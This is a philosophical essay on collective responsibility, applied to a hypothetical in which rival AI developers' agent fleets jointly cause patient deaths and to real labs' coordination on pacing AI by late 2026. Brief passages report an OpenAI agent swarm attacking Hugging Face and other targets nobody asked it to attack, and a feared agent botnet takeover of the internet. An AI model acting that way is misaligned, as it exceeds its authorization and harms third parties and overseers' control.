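In *On the Relation Between Collective Responsibility and Collective Duties* (2020), Niels de Haan accepts part of the motivation for the symmetry principle, agreeing that there is good reason to tie responsibility to the violation of moral demands. But he denies that a group can be responsible only if the group itself violated an obligation. On his view, a group that is not an agent can be responsible because its members violated obligations they had individually or shared. He uses two cases to show this. In one, several people together do something that is wrong in a way we cannot reduce to what each of them did. In the other, their conduct has a consequence that we cannot divide among them.

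A patient's death is a consequence of this second kind. In the joint harm case, each developer arguably violated an individual obligation by releasing a fleet without finding out how it would behave alongside the others. If de Haan is right, this could be enough to make the three together responsible for the deaths, even if they never had an obligation as a group. Lawford-Smith's worry about fairness is weak here, because unfair blame must be unfair to someone, and the set of three companies has no interests apart from theirs. If all three did wrong, none of them has much of a complaint. C would have a complaint if it had tested its fleet against the other two and then stayed out of the marketplace, but in that case we should blame A and B, not the set of three.

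De Haan's view is less helpful in the joint omission case. If no developer was obligated to cap its fleet on its own, none of them violated an obligation by failing to do so. To blame the group, we would have to find some other violation, such as refusing to discuss a common rule, or show that the three developers shared an obligation of the kind Schwenkenbecher defends.

Ludwig (2019), in *From Individual to Collective Responsibility*, avoids Lawford-Smith's question about what had the obligation at the lake. "We lifted a bench" can mean that each of us lifted a bench, or that we lifted one together. On the second reading, several people contributed to one event, the rising of the bench, but no further agent did the lifting. Ludwig treats blame the same way. If we say that a group is responsible, we must be able to translate this into claims about its members, "with none left over for the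 group". Otherwise, he argues, blaming the group would put no pressure on anyone to change.

On Ludwig's reading, the symmetry principle is compatible with holding the litterers responsible. It requires only that the people we blame had obligations, and each litterer had an obligation not to litter. The difficulty is then deciding how much blame each litterer deserves.

Like Zimmerman, Ludwig denies that we should divide blame by causal contribution. He imagines ten men who beat another man to death, each landing the same number of equally hard blows, and supposes that the victim would have survived if any one of them had held back. Dividing the blame would make each man responsible for a tenth of a death, although each intended to kill and the victim is dead. Ludwig concludes that each man is fully responsible for the death. He doubts that our verdict would change even if the harm were easy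 to divide, as when ten thieves steal $100 million from the Denver mint. He also argues that the verdict stays the same when the harm is overdetermined, and when the members of the group foresee the harm but don't intend it.

His general conclusion is that each member is as responsible as they would be if they had acted alone. If this applies to the joint harm case, developer A is as much to blame as a company whose fleet had killed the patients by itself. There is some reason not to extend the conclusion to unintended harm. Dividing the blame for the beating is wrong partly because it would leave out the intention to kill, which all ten men had and carried out. A had no such intention. A company that ignores a known danger can still deserve a great deal of blame, but we cannot infer from a case of murder that it deserves the full amount.

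Ludwig would apply the same view to companies. He thinks "the Supreme Court ruled" is about justices who each contributed by voting, and that an organization, like a group of people lifting a bench, is not a separate agent. Blame for A's decision would therefore have to pass to people who work there. Someone who agrees with Ludwig about the lake but thinks companies can deserve blame has to explain why a company is different, and the obvious answer is that it has a decision procedure.

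### Demands addressed to several agents at once

Another defense of blaming unorganized groups starts from how we address them. Knudsen (2025), in *Groups and Second-Person Competence*, calls them loosely structured groups (LSGs) and defines them as groups with no group-level decision procedure that can still do things their members could not do alone. If I demand that you take your foot off mine, I give you a reason that depends on my claim on you. You could also work out from general principles that stepping on people is bad, but I might feel slighted if you needed to. Knudsen asks whether an LSG can respond to such demands, an ability he considers necessary for holding it accountable.

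Knudsen thinks a group needs three capacities: to sympathize with someone, to act on that sympathy, and to assess its own conduct through attitudes such as guilt. A group has these capacities only if its members exercise their own because they belong to the group, and adjust to one another as they do so. In his main example, several people in an adventure race see a child fall into a lake. None is big enough to rescue the child alone, so after exchanging terrified glances, they do it together. If one of them at first mistook the fall for part of a game, they would see the horror on the others' faces and reconsider. Knudsen regards this as the group's joint sympathy, although only its members feel anything.

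The hundred litterers lack such a capacity, since they don't know that the others exist. Rival developers are a harder case. Knudsen says that even if all the racers cared about the child, they would not sympathize jointly if they had bullied one another earlier and so didn't trust one another to care. Competitors often distrust one another in this way. If each developer worried about the patients but assumed that the other two cared only about sales, the three would fail Knudsen's test. They would be closer to passing it if their safety staff had exchanged warnings about the marketplace and changed their plans in response.

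Knudsen doesn't give a full account of when such groups deserve blame, but he leans toward the view that their members can be jointly blameworthy. His example is a member who does her part in a rescue that fails. She would not be blameworthy if people could be blamed only for their own contributions, but on the joint view she can be proud of what she did and still feel guilty that "we" failed. Schmid's view is that the blame transfers to those who refused to help. This seems better for a developer that did everything it could to obtain a common rule, since any guilt fitting for that developer would be because of something its rivals did.

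We may also be able to criticize an unorganized group without blaming it for any particular act. Mandi Astola, in *Collective Responsibility Should be Treated as a Virtue* (2022), suggests that when we cannot establish whether a group is responsible for something, we should ask whether it is a responsible or an irresponsible group. We could call an industry irresponsible because its members habitually release products before anyone understands how they interact. This avoids the symmetry principle, which is about responsibility for acts. But it doesn't tell us who is to blame for the patients' deaths, and the industry's irresponsibility might consist only of its members' habits.

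### When nobody could have guaranteed a better outcome

Logicians and economists have studied a more precise version of the worry that blaming individuals is not enough. They choose a definition of individual responsibility and look for the responsibility gaps, or voids, that it leaves.

In *Higher-Order Responsibility*, Jiang and Naumov (2025) start from Harry Frankfurt's statement of the principle that people are responsible for what they have done only if they could have done otherwise. They interpret "could have done otherwise" strictly, to mean that an agent had a strategy guaranteed to prevent the bad outcome whatever the other agents did. They illustrate this with two factories on a river, where 15 kilograms of a pollutant are enough to kill the fish.

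Suppose that factory A has 20 kilograms of the pollutant and factory B has 10, and both dump it. A could have guaranteed the survival of the fish by not dumping, but B could not, so only A is responsible. If each factory has 10 kilograms, either could have saved the fish, and both are responsible. But if each has 20 and they decide independently, neither could have guaranteed the fish's survival, because the other might have dumped, so nobody is responsible if the fish die.

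This last result is implausible as a claim about blame. Suppose A dumps its 20 kilograms and B doesn't. A alone has killed the fish, yet on the strict definition it is not responsible, because B might have killed them anyway. That is close to the excuse Thompson rejected, that someone else would have done it, except that here nobody else did. The strict definition is useful for designing procedures in which somebody can always prevent a bad result, but it requires more control than someone needs to deserve blame.

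In the joint harm case, who counts as responsible depends heavily on the definition. Each of the three developers either releases its fleet or stays out, and the harm occurs if at least two release. This happens in four of the eight possible combinations of choices. On the strict definition, no developer is responsible in any of those four, because no developer can guarantee that the harm won't occur. If one stays out, the other two can still cause it.

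Under a less strict definition, a developer is responsible if it could have prevented the harm by staying out, given what the others chose. If only A and B release, either could have prevented the deaths by staying out, so both are responsible. If all three release, the two remaining fleets would still cause the deaths if any one developer stayed out, so nobody is responsible. The table compares these results with those of Braham and van Hees's causal test, under which every fleet that ran is a cause of the deaths.

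| Developers that release a fleet | Could have guaranteed no harm | Could have prevented the harm, given what the others did | Caused the harm on Braham and van Hees's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | Nobody | A and B | A and B |
| A and C | Nobody | A and C | A and C |
| B and C | Nobody | B and C | B and C |
| A, B and C | Nobody | Nobody | A, B and C |

Under the second definition, C oddly removes A's and B's responsibility by joining them, and acquires none itself. The same happens in the lake case. If it takes a hundred pieces of litter to kill the fish and exactly a hundred people drop one each, any of them could have saved the fish by keeping their litter, but if one more person litters, none of them could have done so alone. An extra litterer can hardly make the first hundred innocent. Of the three tests, only the causal one avoids this result, and it leaves no gap in the joint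 harm case if the developers meet Braham and van Hees's other conditions.

Unlike the two friends who forgot to say where they would meet, a developer can always make the bad outcome less likely by staying out, because an extra fleet never makes the marketplace safer. Duijf and Van De Putte prove a related result about committees that decide by applying several criteria. Such committees have no responsibility voids if the rule for combining votes is monotonic, which roughly means that extra support never counts against a proposal.

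The joint omission case is worse for both of the definitions that require control. The danger remains in seven of the eight combinations, all but the one in which every developer caps its fleet. No developer can guarantee safety alone, so on the strict definition there is a gap in all seven. On the definition that holds the others' choices fixed, a developer is responsible only when it is the single holdout, which leaves a gap in the other four combinations, including the actual one, in which none of the three adopts a cap.

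### Deciding in order

Companies rarely release products at the same time, and a later developer can see what an earlier one has done. Jiang and Naumov show that this can shrink a responsibility gap. In their example of two factories with 20 kilograms each, suppose B decides after A and knows what A did. If A held back, B could have guaranteed that the fish lived, so B is responsible if it dumps. A gap remains only if A dumped first.

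They then ask who is responsible for the gap. By holding back, A could have ensured that B would be responsible if the fish died. They call A second-order responsible, meaning responsible for the fact that nobody is responsible. If a conference paper goes unreviewed because the chair never assigned it to anyone, no reviewer is at fault, but the chair is second-order responsible. Jiang and Naumov prove that if a fixed number of agents each act once, in order, somebody is always responsible at some level, and the number of levels needed is never more than the number of agents.

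We can apply this to the joint harm case by supposing that A decides first, then B, then C. If A releases and B stays out, C decides whether the harm occurs and is responsible if it releases. If A stays out and the other two release, both B and C are responsible, since B could have guaranteed safety by staying out. But if A and B both release, C cannot prevent the harm. Neither A nor B could have guaranteed safety, because B and C might both have released even if A had stayed out, and when B decided, A's fleet was already running and C might still have released its own.

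This gap exists only because both A and B released, and either could have avoided it. Both are therefore second-order responsible for the deaths. C is not responsible at any level, even if it released a third fleet into an already failing marketplace and its orders sent more drugs to the wrong places. This analysis is useful for identifying who gave up the chance to leave someone clearly in control, but it should not replace the question of who contributed to the deaths.

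Having agents decide in sequence doesn't always make one of them responsible. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) discusses states where a prisoner on death row gets clemency only if both a board and the governor support it. If the board refuses, the governor cannot overrule it. But the board could not have guaranteed clemency, since the governor might have refused. If the prisoner later turns out to have been innocent, nobody is responsible for the execution on the strict definition, and reversing the order doesn't change this. A shared rule that needs the consent of three developers has the same structure. If A refuses first, B and C can do nothing, and A can say that B or C might have refused anyway.

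The main alternative in this literature is to hold groups responsible. The standard method blames the smallest group that could have prevented the outcome. In the joint harm case, any two of the three developers could have guaranteed safety by both staying out, so three pairs qualify. When all three developers release, the method doesn't single out one pair. When only A and B release, the pair of A and C still qualifies, although C stayed out. Jiang and Naumov add the practical worry that blaming several agents at once can lead to a "circle of blame" in which each points to the others.

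### Duijf on why competitors leave no void

Hein Duijf's *Responsibility Voids and Cooperation* (2018) argues that competitive situations never contain responsibility voids. This is compatible with the results for three rival developers because Duijf defines a void more narrowly than Jiang and Naumov define a gap. Jiang and Naumov count any bad outcome for which no individual is responsible as a gap. Duijf counts an outcome as a void only if the group is to blame for it and no member is. If the group is not to blame, the outcome may be a tragedy, but there is no blame to distribute among the members.

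Duijf bases blame on how people reason as well as on what they could have prevented. People reason individualistically when they ask only what they themselves should do, given what they expect others to do. They reason participatorily when they first ask what "we" should do and then choose an action that fits the best answer. In competitive situations, at least some of the agents reason individualistically, and they may or may not be justified in doing so.

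Duijf argues that if the members are justified in reasoning individualistically, they face a competitive problem. Competition undermines group agency, so on most theories the group is not to blame and there is no responsibility void. If they are not justified, the group may be to blame, but its failure is that its members did not act together. Those who reasoned individualistically are at fault for that, and the group's blame passes to them, so again there is no void.

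When all three developers release, the question on Duijf's account is whether A was entitled to treat the release as a purely competitive decision. A company may reasonably set its prices that way, but it is much less plausible that a company selling purchasing agents to hospitals may ignore what its fleet will do together with its rivals' fleets, particularly after public warnings. Any developer that ignored those combined effects would, on this account, be individually to blame, even though its abstention would have changed nothing.

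His treatment of justified competitors is less convincing as a reply to Held. He assumes that a group must be something like an agent before it can deserve blame, which Held denied and de Haan also denies. Someone who thinks an unorganized group can be to blame will not agree that competition removes the blame.

Duijf does allow for responsibility voids when people cooperate. In one example, two footballers must choose at the same moment whether to play the ball to the left or to the right. Either side would work if both chose it, but they choose different sides and lose the match. Each can accuse the other of failing to anticipate the choice, and nothing settles who is right. A prior agreement or an obvious default would remove the void.

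In another example, two members of a hiring committee want the same thing but have different beliefs about a candidate. One of them is mistaken, and the committee turns down an excellent researcher. That member is to blame if the mistake was careless, but if it was reasonable, there may be nobody to blame. Developers that earnestly tried to agree on a remedy could be in this position. Suppose that A wanted a cap, B wanted joint tests, each had good evidence, and the talks failed because they disagreed about which would work. Nobody might be to blame for the result, whereas three companies that never considered one another would each be at fault. Companies that try and fail through reasonable mistakes have still behaved better, so this isn't a reason to avoid talks. They would also have to show that their mistakes were reasonable, and Duijf suggests that we may raise the standard of justification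 when a void is likely.

### Gaps caused by AI systems

Writing about AI usually uses "responsibility gap" in a different sense, for cases where an AI system makes a decision with serious consequences and it seems that we cannot hold anyone responsible for the result. The joint harm case could contain this kind of gap too, since the agents placed the orders and no employee chose any of those orders. Some philosophers and practitioners have suggested that a group of people might be responsible even where no individual is.

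Isaac Taylor of Stockholm University examined this suggestion in *Collective Responsibility and Artificial Intelligence* (2024) and found that existing philosophical models of collective responsibility would be of limited use. Some don't apply to the cases in question. Others may apply, but the collective responsibility they provide would not remove the problems people associate with nobody being responsible.

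Some writers on military AI are less pessimistic. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS)* (2025) describes collective responsibility as potentially helpful in assigning responsibility for what such weapons do. Wood (2024), replying to Taylor, doubts that the gap is common, because in almost all cases one or more people are obviously responsible for deploying a weapon and for what follows. The developers' case is similar, because A's managers chose to release the fleet, even though they didn't choose the orders that sent drugs to the wrong places. This answers the worry that only machines were involved, but it doesn't settle how far A is responsible for an outcome that also depended on B or C.

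Taylor's second reason is especially strong when the group's members are rivals. Suppose we concluded that A, B and C were to blame together but that none was to blame individually. The set could not apologize to the patients' families, and each company could agree that the set was to blame without accepting that the company itself had done anything wrong.

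## How organized the leading AI developers were by December 2026

We stipulated that Developers A, B and C have no joint decision procedure, but the real companies might have one, at least for some purposes. So we need to know what the companies have agreed on and whether anyone can enforce those agreements.

### Contacts before 2026

Unlike Held's passengers, the leading developers were never strangers to one another. In July 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for sharing safety research and good practice. That month, seven companies made voluntary safety commitments to the Biden administration, and eight more did so that September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen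 companies, among them Zhipu AI from China, promised to publish the levels of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those levels.

Keeping the Seoul promise might have required a company to stop. But the promise was not a common rule, because each of the sixteen companies chose its own thresholds and all of them could have kept it while stopping at different points.

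### The statements of September 12

In early September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic rather than contribute to what he saw as a race between Anthropic and OpenAI to build systems that nobody could control. In a post quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, he wrote, "Neither company is acting responsibly." Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend), publicly supported him. Two days before Coxon's announcement, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had written that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer.

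On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" (Amodei 2026). His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the building of the next generation of AI, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face and other targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He uses "pacing" to mean that companies should take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and that outside evaluators should confirm that they have, but not that companies should halt training.

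Amodei's plan has three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of its own employees.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed that day to the first step, which a company can take alone. Amodei said the second step, which includes a common limit on pace, would need coordination across the industry and, for some measures, government support.

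Three rivals responded within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). At about 11 a.m., Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the developer formerly called xAI, wrote "Dario is right." At 12:30 p.m., OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier." At 7 p.m., Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, wrote that the details needed working through but that "the direction is correct for meeting this critical moment."

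Only Altman promised to act. According to TheWrap, he called evaluators with employee-like access a great idea and added "we will do the same", which commits OpenAI to the first step but not the second. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* similarly reports that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan. Hassabis approved of the general direction, but he doesn't run Google, so his post was not a decision by the company.

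The leaders also seem to have meant different things by slowing down. Amodei wanted agreed limits on the rate of progress. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk later said research itself was unlikely to slow, but companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Altman expected safety work to slow OpenAI down. Quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, he said progress "should be slower than it otherwise could be" and pointed to the cost of monitoring and of safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a system is safe.

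The companies may have come closer to a joint decision procedure in private. TheWrap, citing The Information, reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had discussed a standards body to coordinate model testing. Altman reportedly thought the labs would have to create it without the US government's support. But such a body would decide how to test models, not how fast to improve them.

### The White House Accord

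On September 29, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI). The signatories included all four companies from September 12. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign.

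The accord starts from the idea that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. Each company agrees to monitor its models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent outside auditor, and put a board committee in charge of all this. These commitments cover controls and audits but not how fast the companies develop AI.

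President Trump told reporters that the companies were "going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). The accord's text doesn't support this, because it gives no signatory authority over another. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it establishes no common auditor or single testing method. The only thing the signatories promise to do together is meet regularly to set standards and best practices.

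Trump also called the Accord "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*), but it has no legal force. A company that ignored it would face criticism, but the other five signatories could do nothing except complain. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) raises the possibility that the Federal Trade Commission could act against a company that breaks a public promise.

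The Accord gained deadlines on December 3, when the six companies met the administration's AI task force, chaired by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. Each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls by December 31, and to have minimum internal standards for those controls by January 31, 2027. The White House said the companies "will aim" to have their board committees meet by that date too, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan adds that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

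### The Paris Call and the cryptography statement

On November 9, President Macron brought governments and companies together to sign the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Six countries and ten companies signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and Cohere. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* lists the United States, China, Google and Meta among the non-signatories. The US Treasury secretary attended the meeting, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026), but two months earlier he had rejected a pause, arguing that China would not pause either.

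The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) opens by referring to a "shared interest and common responsibility" in building safe AI. "Common responsibility" could mean one that the signatories bear together or one that each bears individually. The commitments mostly fit the second reading, since each party, according to ABC Color, takes on responsibilities that match its role. Developers promise to disclose the known risks of their systems, let qualified outsiders evaluate the systems, and build mechanisms for interrupting them.

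Other commitments are more collective. The signatories will publish non-sensitive test results in a shared public repository, strengthen early warnings about serious incidents, and study whether to create a dedicated mechanism for cooperation. According to a passage quoted by BetaKit, shutdowns should help "to prevent cascading systemic risks", which is the kind of failure that kills the patients in the joint harm case. But a developer can shut down only its own agents, and the signatories have not authorized anyone to halt all the fleets at once.

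None of these commitments limits how fast a company may improve its models, and none is binding. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacks teeth. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor quoted in Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?*, does not object to the declaration's contents but expects it to fail unless regulators follow up.

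The December 5 statement on cryptography involved only two companies, but they worked together much more closely. Anthropic and OpenAI had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI published the same text on their own websites, each with its own name first in the title. They say they reported the weaknesses to the US government, are withholding their methods, and will both move their systems to safer standards by the first half of 2027. To publish a shared text, the two rivals needed some way to agree on what it said, so for this purpose they were at least as organized as Collins's three friends at the beach.

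The two companies did not agree to slow down, however. They argued against restraint in the one area where they took a joint position, research into cryptography. They cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser for the view that slowing legitimate research will not keep adversaries from making similar discoveries. That judgment was not about AI development as a whole.

| Agreement | Companies | Who decides | What a defector faces | Does it cover pace? |
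|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statements of September 12 | Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX; Google DeepMind's chair | Each company for itself | Criticism | In general terms, with no limit |
| White House Accord | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | Each for itself, though all six agreed on dates with the government | Criticism, perhaps a regulator | No |
| Paris Call | Ten, including Anthropic, Cohere, Mistral and OpenAI | Each for itself | Criticism | No |
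| Cryptography statement | Anthropic and OpenAI | Both for the text, each for its own systems | Criticism | No |

By the first week of December, the companies had not announced a joint agreement on pace or a joint body with power over it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published eleven weeks after his first essay, Amodei (2026) asked for legislation that would include limits on how fast AI can improve itself. He described the steps Anthropic had taken in the meantime as voluntary and unilateral.

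### Whether the companies form a collective

Lawford-Smith's three conditions for a collective are easy to meet, and the Accord's six signatories may meet them for auditing. Their goals don't conflict, since one company's audit doesn't prevent another's, and their regular meetings are a kind of procedure. All six accepted the December 3 dates, which suggests that they intend the results of these meetings to affect their own decisions. The timetable also assigns each company a role, though all six have the same role.

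On the other hand, each company may have agreed to dates only for itself, like Collins's two drivers turning left. How they handled a disagreement would show which is true. If a meeting adopted a testing standard that Meta had opposed, and Meta followed it anyway, the six would clearly have a way of deciding as a group. No such case was public by early December, so there is little evidence that they form a collective.

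It is also unclear who would belong to this collective. Trump signed the Accord too, and a government task force met with the companies to set the dates, so the members might be six companies and the US administration.

The companies fail Lawford-Smith's test on the question of pace. Amodei's essay proposed a common goal but no procedure for deciding how much each company should slow down. Without a procedure, the others had no results to act on and no one had roles to assign. The Accord's meetings could provide a procedure, since a group that can settle one question can often take up another. The six might then have an obligation concerning pace, but only if an attempt to slow down would probably succeed. That seems doubtful while the administration opposes a slowdown and Musk expects research to carry on as before.

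### Whether they form a coalition

Collins's coalitions need no procedure, but their members must have a commonly known goal and be disposed to work together towards it. The September statements do not meet these conditions on the pace of AI development. The four leaders publicly voiced agreement, so each knew that the others had done so. But they described different goals, and each knew only what the others had said.

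There was some reason to doubt that they meant it. TheWrap quotes an analyst, Carolina Milanesi, who thought the essay would help Anthropic with investors before its public offering. Axios quotes Alex Bores, a New York legislator, on technology companies that say one thing and pay lobbyists to do the opposite. Bores pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they didn't, everyone would know they wanted rules that favored them. Rival developers could have had the same doubts.

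Anthropic and OpenAI do plausibly form a coalition around outside evaluation, even if each also has commercial reasons for wanting it. OpenAI's Sam Altman matched Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators within three hours, and both companies later signed the Accord and the Paris Call.

In his second essay, Amodei describes how he thinks good practices spread. He tells new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which practice drew them to Anthropic, and after a few have done so, those companies nearly always take more interest in that practice. He says such effects "often happen implicitly and in a decentralized manner". This is close to what Lawford-Smith calls mutual responsiveness, in which people reliably act together without a plan.

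But the mechanism works for practices that help a company compete for staff. Embedded evaluators may do that, whereas a speed limit makes a company less competitive unless its rivals adopt one too. Amodei concedes that a company in the lead does more to improve the others' practices but also accelerates the field. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, concludes that Anthropic's strategy leads its rivals to race for superintelligence as well as for better safety, and doubts that this is a good trade. So by responding to one another, these companies may become better audited and also develop AI faster.

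### Held's conditions

If Held is right, the companies can still be open to blame for the pace of AI development, since she doesn't require a collective or a coalition. But her conditions concern a failure that has already happened. No catastrophe of the kind Amodei fears had happened by December 2026, so at that point she could blame the companies only for not having organized themselves.

The developers' awareness of the danger is hard to dispute after September. At least the companies that discussed a standards body also seem to meet Petersson's requirement that the members have considered what they could do as a group. Schmid would look for members who think of the problem as "ours", and Amodei comes close to this when he writes that every frontier company should act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it.

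The remedy is less obvious than the danger. Amodei says that companies in democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian states, or Chinese projects would overtake them. A reasonable person could therefore think that a short slowdown was clearly favorable and a long one was not. The leaders also disagree about what slowing down means, so Held could not blame the companies for failing to adopt any particular limit. Outside audits are a much more obvious step, and all six signatories have promised them, so a company without an auditor in January would have little excuse.

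The charge of failing to organize is stronger. It was obvious by September 12 that the companies needed some way of deciding about pace, and they could at least have begun talks on one. Amodei worried that within six to twelve months a swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Nearly half of the shorter period had passed by early December. Three months is not long for rivals to negotiate, and the reported talks about a standards body count in favor of the companies that took part. But if a disaster came in the spring and the companies still had no way of deciding about pace, Held's charge would be hard to answer.

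### What the companies intend to do together

Kutz's principle requires participatory intentions, and it applies most clearly to the cryptography statement, because Anthropic and OpenAI each intended to do its part in a joint disclosure. In the statement, they tell the public that the weaknesses are not an immediate threat. If that turned out to be wrong and people were harmed by relying on it, both companies would be accountable for misleading them, even if only one company's discovery was dangerous.

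The Accord is a harder case, because most of it commits each company to act on its own. Six companies that each hire an auditor are not necessarily acting together. But they also promised to set standards together, and each presumably intends to take part. Kutz would hold them accountable for the standards they produce, but not for everything a signatory does with its own models.

This could matter in the joint harm case. Under the Accord, each company checks that its own technology "behaves as intended", and the auditor then checks that company's controls. If the six settled on standards that tested each fleet alone, they would share the kind of norm that could make them all complicit in the deaths, even a signatory whose own agents never entered the marketplace. The companies can avoid this by including interactions between fleets in their standards.

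The race itself still doesn't pass Kutz's test. Coxon described Anthropic and OpenAI as racing, but that doesn't show either company intends to do its part in a race.

### Which companies belong to the set

Petersson warns that the set of those who failed to prevent a harm has no natural limit, and that problem arises here too. The set could be the four companies whose leaders agreed in September, the six that signed the Accord, or every leading developer, including those in China. It is reasonable to choose the companies that would have to take part for the joint action to work, so the set may differ from task to task.

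| Set | Auditing | Disclosure | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, SpaceX | Perhaps part of a collective, through the Accord | Anthropic and OpenAI have acted jointly, but not all four | Agreement in words only |
| The Accord's six signatories | Perhaps a collective | Two signed the Paris Call; Google and Meta did not | No agreement |
| All leading developers, including Chinese ones | Unorganized | Unorganized | Unorganized |

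Auditing is useful even if only some companies do it, because it can find faults in one company's models whatever the others do. The six signatories are therefore a sensible group to judge on auditing, and Microsoft's absence doesn't excuse them. Nvidia is an odd member because it mainly supplies chips to the others, but its models can be audited too. Disclosure is also useful to some extent when only some companies do it. Anthropic and OpenAI could warn the government about the cryptography they had studied without waiting for Google.

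The choice of which developers to include in the set matters most for the task of controlling the pace of development. If the four companies slowed down and Meta did not, Meta would catch up, and TheWrap reports that Meta did not respond to questions about Amodei's proposal. The same is true of the Chinese developer DeepSeek. How soon this would matter depends on the size of the American lead, and commentators disagree about that. TheWrap describes China as about even with the United States, whereas the blogger Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thinks that Anthropic and OpenAI dominate the frontier and that China is too far behind for a slowdown to threaten their position.

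If American companies are six months ahead of Chinese developers, they could give up several months for safety work without falling behind, and they could not use DeepSeek as an excuse for not doing so. They would need Chinese developers to join them only for a longer slowdown. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's argument, "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," is therefore good against a long pause but weak against a short one. If the two countries are level, the argument works against both, and developers could slow down safely only as a group that includes both countries, which is the largest and least organized group.

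Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, objected that Amodei's plan would let a few powerful labs in one country decide how fast the technology should advance. In a response quoted by the Los Angeles Times, he wrote that such rules "cannot be written by a small group of commercially aligned companies". If the four formed a group agent, it would be easier to blame them when things went wrong, but they would also have more power over companies that had no say in their decisions.

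In China, the state newspaper Global Times dismissed the proposal as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI, according to Alberto. This makes a shared goal on pace unlikely for now, although the dismissal came from a newspaper and not from DeepSeek or another developer. Amodei expects rival governments to accept a ban on obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, most easily, followed by testing models before release, then a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and lastly a full slowdown or pause.

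## What one developer's restraint changes

A manager at an AI company who proposes to slow down will probably hear that it would achieve nothing: if we stop, someone else will do it. Thompson rejected this excuse for public officials and Gardner distrusted it in arms dealers, but it is harder to dismiss when the rivals are real and close behind. Written out as an argument, it goes like this:

1. If we hold back, our rivals will go ahead anyway.
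2. So the outcome will be no better if we hold back.
3. An act is wrong because of its results only if the outcome would have been better without it.
4. So our going ahead is not wrong because of its results.

People who assert step 2 may mean that restraint would make no difference, that it would make a small difference which the company treats as zero, or that it would make things worse because a less careful rival would take the lead. If they mean the second, step 2 is false. The three claims can't all be true of the same decision, but people can easily switch between them in conversation.

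The philosopher Derek Parfit (1988), in *What We Together Do*, distinguishes three cases by imagining a map on which better outcomes are higher ground. If my act makes no difference, I am in a flat valley, where no step I take alone leads upward. If I could improve things a little, I am on a slope. If changing course alone would make things worse, I am on a peak, though there may be a higher one that we could reach together.

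### Acts that make no difference alone

When all three fleets run in the joint harm case, no company could have saved the patients by staying out, so step 3 seems to clear all of them. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, tests this kind of reasoning on two gunmen who shoot the same person at the same moment, where either bullet alone would have killed. Given what the other did, neither gunman made any difference, but it would be absurd to conclude that neither acted wrongly. Parfit therefore rejects step 3 and argues that an act which makes nobody worse off can still be wrong if it is one of a set of acts that together harm people.

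Parfit then has to say which acts belong to the set. The victim would also have lived if the two gunmen and Fred Astaire had all acted differently, but Astaire had nothing to do with it. So Parfit picks the smallest group whose members could have spared the victim by all acting differently. This works for two gunmen, but in the joint harm case it picks out three different pairs of developers. Parfit noticed the same difficulty in a case where five people stand on a platform to lift trapped miners and four would have been enough, and he admitted that his definition needed an addition.

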